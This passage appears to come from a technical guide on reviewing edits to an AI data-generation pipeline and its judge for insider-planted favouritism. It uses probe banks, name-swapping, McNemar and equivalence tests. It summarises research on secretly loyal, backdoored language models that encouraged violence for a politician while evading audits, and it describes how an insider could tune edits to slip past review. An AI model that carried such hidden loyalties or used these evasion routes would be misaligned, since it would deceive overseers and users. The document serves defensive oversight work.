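The odds of detection are much worse for smaller subsets. If the edit affects only 500 inputs in a million, one review with 200 groups catches it less than 8% of the time, and even a group that overlaps the affected subset will contain at least 250 unaffected inputs. An insider could also choose inputs that share a spelling or a turn of phrase, which embeddings may not group together. The reviewer still has to decide what to count in each group, and counting a thousand company names won't reveal an edit that favours a politician.

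Keeping the slices secret also becomes less effective over time. Each time the reviewer blocks an edit, its author learns something about where the reviewer looked, and an insider on the review team may know the slices from the start.

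## Held-out probes and tests aimed at particular harms

Every slice contains only inputs that the generator already receives, so slices can miss harms that appear on rare inputs. Suppose an edit makes the generator favour Northvale only when a public hospital asks about a contract worth more than a million dollars, and the million seed inputs include four such requests. That is too few to estimate a rate, but a later batch could contain thousands if the developer buys a collection of procurement questions. A probe is a test input that someone writes to provoke a suspected behaviour. Here, the reviewer can write 300 such hospital requests and run both versions of the generator on them. A probe is held out if the people who write generator edits never see it.

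A probe measures what the generator does in a situation, but not how often that situation arises. If the edit raises Northvale's rate on hospital requests by 12 percentage points, it currently changes about one record in two million. The reviewer needs both numbers to judge the harm.

Probes should enter the pipeline where ordinary inputs do. In a pipeline like *FineInstructions*, they should be added to the queries so that the filters, the template writer and the judge all process them. If the reviewer gave a probe directly to the model that writes the answers, the test would miss a change to a filter. Probes should also resemble ordinary inputs in length, spelling and tone, because a generator may treat a stiffly worded question differently. The reviewer has to delete the resulting records before training, or the new model will be trained on them.

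### Swapping the name in a fixed request

The most useful kind of probe for finding favouritism is matched substitution. The reviewer keeps a request fixed, swaps the company, politician or country it mentions, and compares how much the edit changes the answers for each name. Take a request from a chain of bakeries that has an offer from a supplier and asks whether to sign for three years. The reviewer runs it with Northvale and with four fictitious rivals, and counts the answers in favour of signing:

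| Supplier named in the request | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northvale | 52% | 74% | +22 |
| Eastmere | 50% | 61% | +11 |
| Southlea | 38% | 47% | +9 |
| Westholt | 41% | 53% | +12 |
| Midbourne | 47% | 55% | +8 |
| Average of the four rivals | 44% | 54% | +10 |

The new version favours Northvale over its rivals by 20 points, but the old version already favoured it by 8, perhaps because the underlying model had read good things about the firm. Comparing Northvale only with its own past is misleading too. Its rate rose by 22 points, but the rivals' rates also rose, by 10 points on average, as one would expect from an edit that asks for a single clear recommendation. The reviewer has to subtract both:

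(74 − 52) − (54 − 44) = 12 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. It measures how much more the edit helped Northvale than it helped similar firms.

The ten percentages, one per supplier for each version, are all estimates, so their errors add up. By the same reasoning as in the two-proportion formula, detecting a 12-point difference with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 310 answers per supplier from each version, or 3,100 in all. If the reviewer has no particular suspect and tests each of the five firms against the other four, the Bonferroni correction raises the 310 to about 460. The answers should come from many differently worded requests, with the same wordings used for every supplier.

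For politicians and countries there may be no simple event to count, so a judge can rate how favourable each answer is. Any bias the judge has towards one name mostly cancels out if the same judge rates both versions. A difference can still have an innocent explanation. For example, if the edit adds newer source documents reporting that Eastmere recalled a product, Eastmere should lose recommendations. The reviewer should ask the author to explain the result before treating it as favouritism.

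### What auditors find without knowing the beneficiary

Matched substitution requires the reviewer to guess both the name and the situation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much an auditor has to know. They audited seven language models that were secretly loyal to one politician. When users with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the models encouraged them, even if the act was violent. The models behaved normally in other conversations. This evidence is indirect, because these were finished models rather than generators and the behaviour was far cruder than a preference for a supplier.

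In test conversations that matched both the situation and the politician, the models showed the behaviour 56% to 77% of the time. Auditors who had to find it did much worse. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model outright about its loyalty or writing the beginning of its answer for it. At each level of knowledge, they collected 150 answers from each model, and a person confirmed every detection:

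| What the auditor knew | Detections, four main models | Detections, three models trained on more diluted data |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also the situation that sets off the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 3% to 6% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Both | 5% to 17% | 0.7% to 4% |

Zero detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and many of the fixed prompts were questions about the loyalty that did not recreate the situation. But Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, and it never triggered the behaviour at the first three levels either, even when its instructions described the situation.

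When given both the name and the situation, Petri elicited loyal behaviour in 8 to 14 of 20 conversations with each main model. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations before loyalty training and in 8 of 20 afterwards. An auditor who saw only the trained model could have mistaken those 8 for proof that the training had caused them. In a generator review, the old version provides the necessary comparison.

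Lamerton and Roger also swapped the politician's name. With the situation known, the fixed techniques detected loyalty to the real beneficiary in 9 of 50 answers (18%) from one model, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of four other politicians. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 9 to 4 about one time in four. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the real beneficiary from the others, but not when Petri was given only the name.

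The choice of comparison names also affects the result. In one of the seven models, the loyalty spread to politicians who resembled the beneficiary, appearing in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them but in none of 11 about a less similar figure. If a reviewer compares Northvale only with very similar firms, the edit may help those firms too, which would make the difference in differences too small. Including a few dissimilar firms reduces this risk.

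The part of the study closest to a generator review examined training data instead of models. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and had a language model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5, using a prompt that did not mention loyalty. In the dataset with 12.5% of its data poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. The figure was 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%.

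The apparent decline could easily be chance, because the counts are tiny. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92% for 5 of 7 and from 6% to 79% for 1 of 3. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, which suggests that the top rating missed more than half of them. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged record is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when the record encourages political violence, but a recommendation of Northvale would look harmless. Even their most diluted dataset had 125 times the concentration of bad records found in a dataset with 250 in a million. At that lower concentration, 100 random records would include a bad one only 2.5% of the time. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated poisoning might evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

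### Every name in every situation

Lamerton and Roger call testing every possible beneficiary in every plausible situation prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of suspicions. They point out that the number of combinations is the number of beneficiaries multiplied by the number of situations. Each combination might take 20 automated conversations plus the judge's work.

The LessWrong essay *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* is more optimistic. It lists the people an attacker would most plausibly serve, such as senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and estimates about 25 high-priority names. Adding every insider with access to training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. The essay calls both numbers "tractably small", but they are its author's own estimates and count only names.

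Suppose the reviewer tests 25 names in 40 situations, with 310 answers from each version for every combination. That takes 620,000 outputs, close to the size of the whole batch in the Northvale example, before any correction for running a thousand tests. With 2,000 names it takes nearly 50 million, and Northvale would probably not be on either list of names.

The reviewer can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed by spreading each name's 310 answers over all 40 situations. Testing 25 names then takes 15,500 outputs. This works if the edit favours a name in nearly every situation, but if it does so in only one of the 40, a 12-point shift averages out to 0.3 points and the test will miss it. Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking the candidates by how plausible the threat is.

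### Building a probe bank

A probe bank is a stored collection of probes, and a threat model tells the reviewer what to put in it. Each entry starts from someone who would gain. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names hostile states, executives at AI companies and other powerful actors. The reviewer then asks in what situation a biased record would help that party, what the record would contain, and which names to swap in for comparison:

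| Who would gain | Situation | Harmful answer | Names to swap in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier with a friend on the staff | A buyer wants one recommendation | Recommends that supplier | Rival suppliers |
| The developer's chief executive | A user asks who should control a company | Defends that executive's control | Executives of other companies |
| A foreign government | An official asks about a border dispute | States its claim as fact | The other government |
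| An employee seeking influence over later models | A user wants criteria for grading another model | Adds one that favours the employee | Other employees |

The last row follows an example in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In that example, a model has a hidden goal to advance one person's interests and make other AI systems loyal to that person too.

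Reviewers can also base probes on past incidents. In July 2025, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, users found that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. A reviewer could write questions on which Musk and other well-known executives disagree, and check whether an edit moves the answers towards any one executive's views.

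Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also describes two ways loyalties vary, which help reviewers check a bank of probes for gaps. A loyalty may appear only after a narrow trigger or in any context, and it may produce one fixed action or leave the model to choose whatever would help the named party. Probes are least likely to find a loyalty with a narrow trigger, because the reviewer would have to guess the trigger. If the model can choose its action, counting one event isn't enough, and a judge has to rate how much the answer helps the named party.

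The people who write generator edits should not hold the probe bank. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system with the same separation. One team supplies the test data and sets the requirements, another submits new models, and the system returns only "pass" or "fail". When testing a generator, a reviewer who saves every intermediate output also saves the probes, so the review should write its logs where the edit's author can't read them. Splitting the bank between two holders would limit what one member of the review team could leak.

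As a starting point, the bank might contain 40 situations in ten wordings each, or 400 probes. Every review should run all of them, since any one could expose a problem. If an edit passes, its author learns only that it passed. When an edit fails, an honest author needs an example to fix the problem, so the reviewer could show up to three failed probes and then retire them. With twenty failed reviews a year, the holders would replace at most 60 probes, or 15% of the bank. They should also retire any probe that leaks, or that someone has read before moving to the generator team. Nobody appears to have tested these numbers on real edits.

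### Resubmitting until the tests pass

As with secret slices, an author learns something from each result without ever seeing a probe, and this can badly distort a test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from training data and checks it on a holdout set, which is data set aside for testing. Each set had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by a coin toss, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

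The analyst had, without any dishonesty, fitted the classifier to the holdout set's random quirks by checking the variables against that set. In the same way, an author who adjusts a prompt after every failure can unintentionally end up with an edit that passes a fixed set of probes and still does harm elsewhere. An insider would produce such an edit on purpose.

Dwork and colleagues limit the damage by counting the possible histories of test results. After *k* pass-or-fail results there are at most 2ᵏ histories, so a given author has at most 2ᵏ different edits that could come next. If any one harmful edit has probability β of passing by luck, the chance that the next submission is harmful and passes is at most 2ᵏβ. With β at 1%, five earlier results raise that limit to 32%.

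Renggli and colleagues use the same argument to calculate sample sizes. Estimating one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, takes about 46,000 labelled examples. Testing 32 models on the same examples takes 63,000 if the developers see no results until the end, but 157,000 if they see a result after each one. If the developers replace the test set as soon as a model passes, 63,000 examples are enough again, because until then they have seen only failures and there is only one possible history of results at each step.

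That rule suits a demanding test that most submissions fail. Most generator edits are harmless and should pass, so the reviewer would run out of probes within weeks. SparseValidate, a method from Dwork and colleagues, fits this case better because it sets separate limits on the total number of tests and the number of failures. If the reviewer replaces the bank after 32 reviews or the second failure, whichever comes first, only 528 different histories of passes and failures can precede a review, instead of more than four billion. About 77,000 examples would then be enough for the accuracy test of Renggli and colleagues, according to their formula.

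Three submissions is a workable limit for a single edit. If each harmful attempt has at most a 1.7% chance of passing, and the author learns only that the earlier ones failed, the chance that any of the three passes is at most 5%. In the bakery example, allowing three submissions raises the sample from 310 answers to about 655 for each supplier and version. If the reviewer shows the author any failed probes, new ones have to replace them before the next attempt, or the calculation no longer holds.

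After a third failure, a different engineer should write the edit from its declared purpose alone. This takes the wording out of an insider's control and does little harm to an honest author. The three-failure limit should apply to the edit's purpose rather than to its author, because an insider could otherwise ask a colleague to submit the fourth attempt. The limit can't stop an author from trying for a smaller shift. With 655 answers, a 6-point shift towards Northvale would still pass nearly half the time on each attempt.

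Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied repeated updates to medical software, where new test data is scarce. They treat every update as unacceptable until the data show otherwise, so a small sample leads to rejection instead of approval, which is a safer default against an insider. Their methods approve more good updates than a plain Bonferroni correction. But one of them gains its advantage by assuming that developers won't deliberately use earlier results to overfit the test data, which is what an insider would do.

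### Secret probes and open tests

The case for keeping the probe bank secret is that an insider with a copy could try wordings in private until one passes, then submit only that one. A limit on submissions wouldn't stop this, and even a public list of names would show which beneficiaries nobody is checking.

However, outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is good or whether anyone ran it. The bank's holders may be reluctant to write probes about their own executives, and one of the holders may be the insider. Open tests also attract useful criticism. Because Lamerton and Roger published examples of their audit prompts and the full monitoring prompt, readers can see that the monitor had no instruction to look for favouritism.

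A developer can combine the two by writing one large pool of probes and randomly splitting it into an open half and a secret half. Authors can test against the open half as often as they like. An ordinary edit should do about equally well on both halves, so an edit that does much worse on the secret half was probably tuned to the open one. Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, uses a similar comparison. The analyst gets only a confirmation if the results on the training data and the holdout set agree, and a figure with random noise added if they don't. Even a noisy figure gives an insider a hint, so the plain yes or no used in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) is safer.

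The developer can also publish the kinds of beneficiary and situation the bank covers, the number of probes and the rule for passing. Before the review, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the secret probes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, so the developer can later prove that nobody altered the probes after seeing the results. Renggli and colleagues release old test sets to developers once they are no longer needed for testing, and a developer could likewise release retired probes to the public with the results. Outsiders could then check old reviews but not recent ones, unless the developer lets an independent auditor hold part of the current bank.

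## Counting flipped labels when the judge or rubric changes

An edit to only the judge or its rubric changes which responses the judge prefers, but the generator still writes the same responses, so counts of raw outputs don't show the edit's effect. The reviewer instead gives the old and new judges the same pairs of responses and looks at the label flips, which are the pairs where the two judges prefer different responses.

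### From verdict to preference label

A judge of this kind reads a request, two responses and a rubric, and picks the better response. The pipeline then stores a preference label, which is a record of the request with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, note that such judges increasingly replace people as the source of labels for two common training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the main model to write responses that score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer skips the reward model and trains the main model directly to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

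Both methods usually assume that each response has a score, *r*, and that the scores determine how often one response beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*B − *r*A))

Training adjusts the scores until they match the labels. If answers that recommend Northvale win half their comparisons with equally good answers that recommend Eastmere, both get the same score. If the judge starts choosing the Northvale answers 57% of the time, they score higher by ln(57/43), or about 0.28.

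### Running both judges on the same pairs

The procedure adapts the one for comparing two versions of a generator:

1. Draw a sample of response pairs and freeze it.
2. Run the old judge on every pair, once in each answer order.
3. Run the new judge in the same way.
4. Run the old judge again, to measure how often it disagrees with itself.
5. Count the flips in each direction separately.

The pairs have to stay fixed because even an unchanged judge makes different mistakes on different material. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In a test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored. If the responses and the judge change together, the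 reviewer can't tell which of them flipped the labels.

Running the judge on both answer orders exposes position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the answers on a benchmark of 419 pairs. The weakest judge changed its verdict on 32% of them, and a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7, did so on 14.7%. Many pipelines query the judge only once, in one order. The reviewer should determine the labels by the pipeline's own rule and use the extra order to check whether the edit has made position bias worse.

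The old judge has to be run twice because its verdicts can change between runs on the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. At temperature zero, the figures fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Two single runs disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority. For example, a judge that picks one answer in 86% of runs will give different verdicts in about 24% of pairs of runs.

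Repeating each question and taking a majority vote makes verdicts steadier. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 votes matched the majority of 50 votes 95% of the time on average, though for the harder questions even 50 votes were not enough for that. But a reviewer should use majority voting only if the pipeline does. Suppose the old judge prefers the Northvale answer in 60% of runs and the new one in 90%. Both judges have the same majority verdict, but a pipeline that asks once would produce 30 more Northvale labels per hundred such pairs with the new judge.

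### McNemar's test

Suppose an engineer edits a rubric, and the reviewer runs the judge with the old and new rubrics on 10,000 pairs that people have already labelled. The two versions disagree on 800 pairs. The new version matches the human label on 410 of these and the old version matches it on the other 390, so accuracy rises by 20 pairs, or 0.2 percentage points.

McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which the judges agree and checks whether the flips divide evenly. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is:

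(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If flips are equally likely to go either way, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The test approximates the coin-toss calculation for the 18 supplier requests on which two versions disagreed. With only a few dozen flips, the exact calculation is safer. For accuracy, the statistic is 20²/800, or 0.5, which is well within the range expected by chance.

In 400 of the 10,000 pairs, exactly one of the two answers recommends Northvale. The judges disagree on 60 of these, with 44 flips towards Northvale and 16 away. The statistic is (44 − 16)²/60, or about 13.1. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about once in 2,500 tries. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 slices but not for 200. With 200 slices, the reviewer should draw new Northvale pairs and test only those.

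Even accuracy on the Northvale pairs might not reveal the shift. The 60 flips could divide like this:

| | Towards the human label | Away from the human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Northvale | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| Away from Northvale | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 31 | 29 | 60 |

Accuracy rises by two pairs out of 400, while Northvale gains 28 pairs. This can easily happen when the two answers are about equally good, because people's preferences then split roughly evenly between the suppliers.

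The test for Northvale doesn't use the human labels. The reviewer only needs to know which answer recommends the firm, and software can usually work that out. For a shift of this size, about 225 Northvale pairs give 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The reviewer would need to draw about 5,600 pairs at random from the whole pool to find that many.

A judge's inconsistency weakens this test. If a noisier judge added another 60 flips, split evenly, the totals would be 74 and 46, and the statistic would fall from 13.1 to 6.5. The inconsistency doesn't cause false alarms, because two runs of the same judge are interchangeable and chance flips are equally likely in either direction.

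### Why direction matters more than the number of flips

The simpler rule of blocking an edit if the two judges disagree much more often than the old judge disagrees with itself has the same flaw as Diffy's, because it can miss a shift in the judge's preferences. If the old judge prefers the Northvale answer in half its runs on each of 1,000 pairs and the new judge prefers it in 60%, both disagreement rates are 50%. But about 300 of the flips between the judges go towards Northvale and 200 go away from it, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 20.

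In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) derive a general version of this result. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the chance of choosing one of them moves from *p* to *q*. The flip rate is then only (*p* − *q*)² higher than the average rate at which the two versions disagree with themselves. A shift of 10 percentage points adds one flip per hundred pairs, and a shift of 5 points adds one per four hundred.

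The two patterns also affect training differently. If 8% of labels flip at random, an answer style that used to win 80% of its comparisons wins about 75%, and one that won half still wins half. Flips in one direction change which style wins. If the old judge chose Northvale in 200 of the 400 pairs, the new one chooses it in 228, or 57%, which corresponds to the lead of 0.28 from the earlier example.

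A lead of that size can have a large effect. DPO limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and a constant called β, often set to 0.1, controls the strength of that limit. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.28/β), or about 17 when β is 0.1. A model that initially recommended Northvale 20% of the time would then recommend it about 81% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, so measuring the actual effect requires training a model on the labels.

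### Ties, scores and rubrics with many items

Some judges can declare a tie, and many pipelines drop tied pairs before training, so an edit to the judge or rubric can change each generator's share of wins without flipping any labels. Suppose that on 400 Northvale pairs the old judge chooses Northvale 100 times and the rival 100 times, and calls the other 200 ties. The new judge turns 40 of the rival's wins into ties. After the pipeline drops the ties, Northvale wins 100 of the remaining 160 pairs, or 62.5%, up from 50%. The reviewer should count a move between a win and a tie as half a flip, and can test the total by randomly reversing the direction of each pair's change, as in the permutation tests.

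Verdicts that the software can't read also need their own category. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which two judges debated, the code recorded an unreadable first verdict as a win for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. An edit to the required output format could make such failures more common, which would increase answer A's wins without leaving a record of the cause.

When a judge gives scores, the reviewer should test the decision the pipeline bases on them. *FineInstructions* keeps records that score 4 or 5, so a flip there is a record that moves into or out of that range. A new judge that scores every answer one point higher can let many more records past a pass mark, yet change few labels in a pipeline that compares the scores of two answers.

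Comparing scores is unreliable when the answers are close in quality. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a label based on one score for each answer would be largely noise.

A new judge can also stop distinguishing between answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects the top 30% of proposals by score. Replacing the judge, Mistral-Small 3.1, with version 3.2 changed 59% of the selection, while selecting 30% at random would have changed 70%. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. With that many ties, the tie-breaking rule determines most of the selection, so the reviewer should compare the spread of scores as well as the average.

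Many rubrics score separate items, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. The reviewer should save every item's score and run the test on each item as well as on the final label, because an edit might shift one item heavily towards Northvale while the others hide most of the effect. If the edit changes only the weights, the reviewer can recompute the labels from the saved scores, with no randomness from the judge.

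How the pipeline combines the items also matters. Sprejer and colleagues scored answers with ten judges, one for each quality, and then distorted the judges' scales, for example by making the judges overly generous. A plain average of the ten scores became up to 40% worse at predicting simulated human preferences, while combinations learned by a model stayed fairly steady. However, an insider could also edit the data used to train a learned combination.

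### How far harmless rewording moves a judge

A reviewer needs to know how many flips an innocent edit causes, and *JudgeSense* is the broadest study of this. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge saw each item under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. For example, one asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The judge also answered each instruction twice. After subtracting its disagreement with itself, rewording cost this much agreement on average:

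| Task | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of under 2 points as unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Several judges came from the same vendor and probably share weaknesses. After allowing for that, only the results for coherence and truth clearly exceed the threshold. Much of the coherence loss comes from having five possible answers. It fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two groups, 4 or 5 against 3 or less. *FineInstructions* uses the same cut-off as its pass mark, so in a similar pipeline several per cent of pass-or-fail decisions could change after a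 rewording that was meant to have no effect. A flip count of that size is no reason to block an edit if the flips don't favour one direction in any slice.

The study also found that noise can make a judge look stable. A DeepSeek model gave the same coherence rating twice for only 63% of summaries, and rewording appeared to lower its agreement by just 0.2 points. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating every time, but its agreement fell by 33 points after rewording. The DeepSeek model's agreement was already so low that rewording could not reduce it much further, so Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion from any result where self-agreement is below 90%.

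How the judge is run matters for the same reason. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was run through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. A reviewer should therefore run the judge exactly as the pipeline does and check its self-agreement before drawing conclusions from a low flip count.

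Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* ask for the same judgement. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three annotators certify each rewording. They kept records of AI agents' behaviour fixed and changed only the safety policy the judge applied. Equivalent rewordings flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' own noise. For three of the four main judges, moving exceptions from the rules to a section at the front had the worst effect. Under equivalent rewordings, 18% to 43% of the flips were on cases that human annotators had found clear. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model tested separately, showed no excess flips, so a stronger judge may reduce the problem.

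Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. An edit that changes the standard should produce similarly one-sided flips. If its author claims only to have clarified the wording but the flips go mostly one way, the claim is probably wrong.

Yagubyan tested rewording on 10 of the 29 questions with both judges, using 20 runs per prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and some of the five changes may be due to chance, because the majority on a nearly even question can change without any rewording. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so the result is a poor estimate for ordinary data. But two sound answers that recommend different suppliers are also close in quality, so the pairs an insider cares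 about may be among the easiest to flip.

### When the judge ignores its rubric

A low number of flips can also mean that the judge's verdicts depend little on the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether responses in health conversations met a criterion, then reversed the criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in 16.8% of cases for responses written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another. When they kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that violated it, the verdict reversed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

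The judge was a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the contrasting responses. Bagaria and colleagues checked these by hand, but some of the reversals may still have been faulty, so the true failure rate could be lower. Before trusting a low number of flips, a reviewer can use the same method, reversing one criterion in the old rubric and checking that the verdicts change to match. If they don't, the low number is weak evidence about the edit's wording, because the added sentence may have no effect until the developer installs a judge that follows the rubric more closely. The reviewer should then test the rubric again with the new judge.

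### Replacing the judge model

A new version of the judge may not score the same way as the old one, though developers often treat it as a routine upgrade. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive model versions on essay scoring, and none passed a test of equivalence. The changes in severity varied in size and direction, even within one model family, so a reviewer can't assume that newer judges are always stricter. The models ran on a hosted platform whose version names can point to different software over time, so some of the differences may come from the platform.

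Average accuracy hides many flipped labels. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counts the correct judgements that a newer model loses, and reports a loss of 22.6% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0. Such losses occur even when overall accuracy improves. Yang and colleagues ran McNemar's test on successive MiniMax versions and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons. The test compared only how often each version was right, so verdicts in favour of a particular firm could have shifted without affecting the result, as in the Northvale table.

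### Choosing which flipped pairs people should read

With 800 flips, someone should read a selection, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) offer a way to choose which ones in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* They studied panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks, where the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Their method gives each item a risk score without human labels. The score rises when the panel is uncertain, when individual judges depart from what the others' verdicts predict, and when verdicts change with the answer order or the rubric.

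In the half of items with the lowest risk scores, the majority was wrong 14.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. The score can also flag unanimous verdicts. Every judge chose the wrong answer on one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, but the item got a very high risk score because the verdicts were unusually sensitive to a change in conditions. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak reassurance about a flipped label, especially if they share a model family or training data.

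A reviewer could use these scores to send human readers the flips most likely to be errors. That uses the readers' time well when the edit is honest, but many of the Northvale flips would not be errors, since either answer is defensible. The readers should also get a random sample of flips from any slice where more labels flip in one direction than the other, with the names of the two judges hidden.

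### Testing on the data the judge will label

Developers usually validate a judge on a benchmark of human-labelled pairs. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a rubric edit can pass such validation and still change labels on other data, and that these changes can affect models trained on those labels. The test pairs should therefore come from the data the judge will label and be drawn after the edit is submitted.

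That data rarely has human labels, but the directional test works without them. A few hundred new human labels would still help estimate accuracy, and the reviewer shouldn't replace them with error rates from older material. When Li corrected judges' verdicts on new coding agents using error rates from the previous versions, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

If the developer has not yet generated the responses, the reviewer can approve the edit provisionally and keep the old judge available. Both judges then label a random sample of each new batch, and the batch goes to training only after someone has counted the flipped labels. About 5,600 pairs per batch would be enough to detect a shift like Northvale's.

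## Separating the declared improvement from undeclared changes

Most edits are meant to change the output, so a difference between two versions is not alone a reason to block an edit. An edit meant to shorten answers will alter nearly every record, and the reviewer has to find out whether anything besides length changed. To do that, the reviewer needs a statement, written before the test, of what the edit is meant to change.

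### What the author declares

In the declaration, the author states what the edit will change, on which inputs and by how much, and what must stay the same. For the brevity edit, it might look like this:

| Claim | Inputs | Size | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers get shorter | All | 60 to 80 words shorter on average | Superiority |
| Each supplier's share of recommendations stays the same | Requests to choose a supplier | Within 3 points | Equivalence |
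| Accuracy stays the same | Questions with checkable answers | Within 2 points | Equivalence |
| The share of records that pass the filter stays the same | All | Within 1 point | Equivalence |

A superiority test checks that the improvement is at least as large as the author promised. Suppose the author promised to shorten answers by an average of 60 words. Across 1,000 inputs, the average reduction is 68 words, with a standard deviation of 50 words. The standard error is then 1.6 words, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true average reduction is at least 65 words. The reviewer should compare this bound with 60 words rather than zero, because with 1,000 inputs even a four-word reduction would be statistically significant.

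A claim that something "stays the same" is vague unless the author names a measurement. People interviewed by Reif and colleagues often talked about how similar two sets of outputs were, but they had no common way to measure similarity. One of them wondered whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. A claim that the tone won't change is just as vague until someone decides what to count.

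An insider who chooses the claims for an edit will leave out the one it violates. The reviewer should therefore keep a standard list of claims that apply to every edit, add others specific to each edit, and set the margin for every claim. An insider who wants to help Northvale then has to sign a false statement about supplier recommendations or ask for an exemption, which would attract attention.

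### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose the reviewer runs both versions on 100 supplier requests, and the old version recommends Northvale 20 times and the new one 26 times. If the reviewer treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 5.9 points and a p-value of 0.31, so it is not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to +18 points, so the result is compatible both with no change and with the rise to 30% that the reviewer is trying to catch. If a non-significant result were enough for approval, an insider could get almost any edit through by keeping the sample small.

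Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often make this mistake and recommends a test whose null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as a stated margin. The reviewer accepts the versions as equivalent only if the data reject that hypothesis. Medical researchers, for example, use such tests to check that a cheaper drug is no worse than an expensive one (Lakens, 2016).

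The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If *d* is the observed difference, SE its standard error and δ the margin, the versions pass at a 5% error rate when both of these hold:

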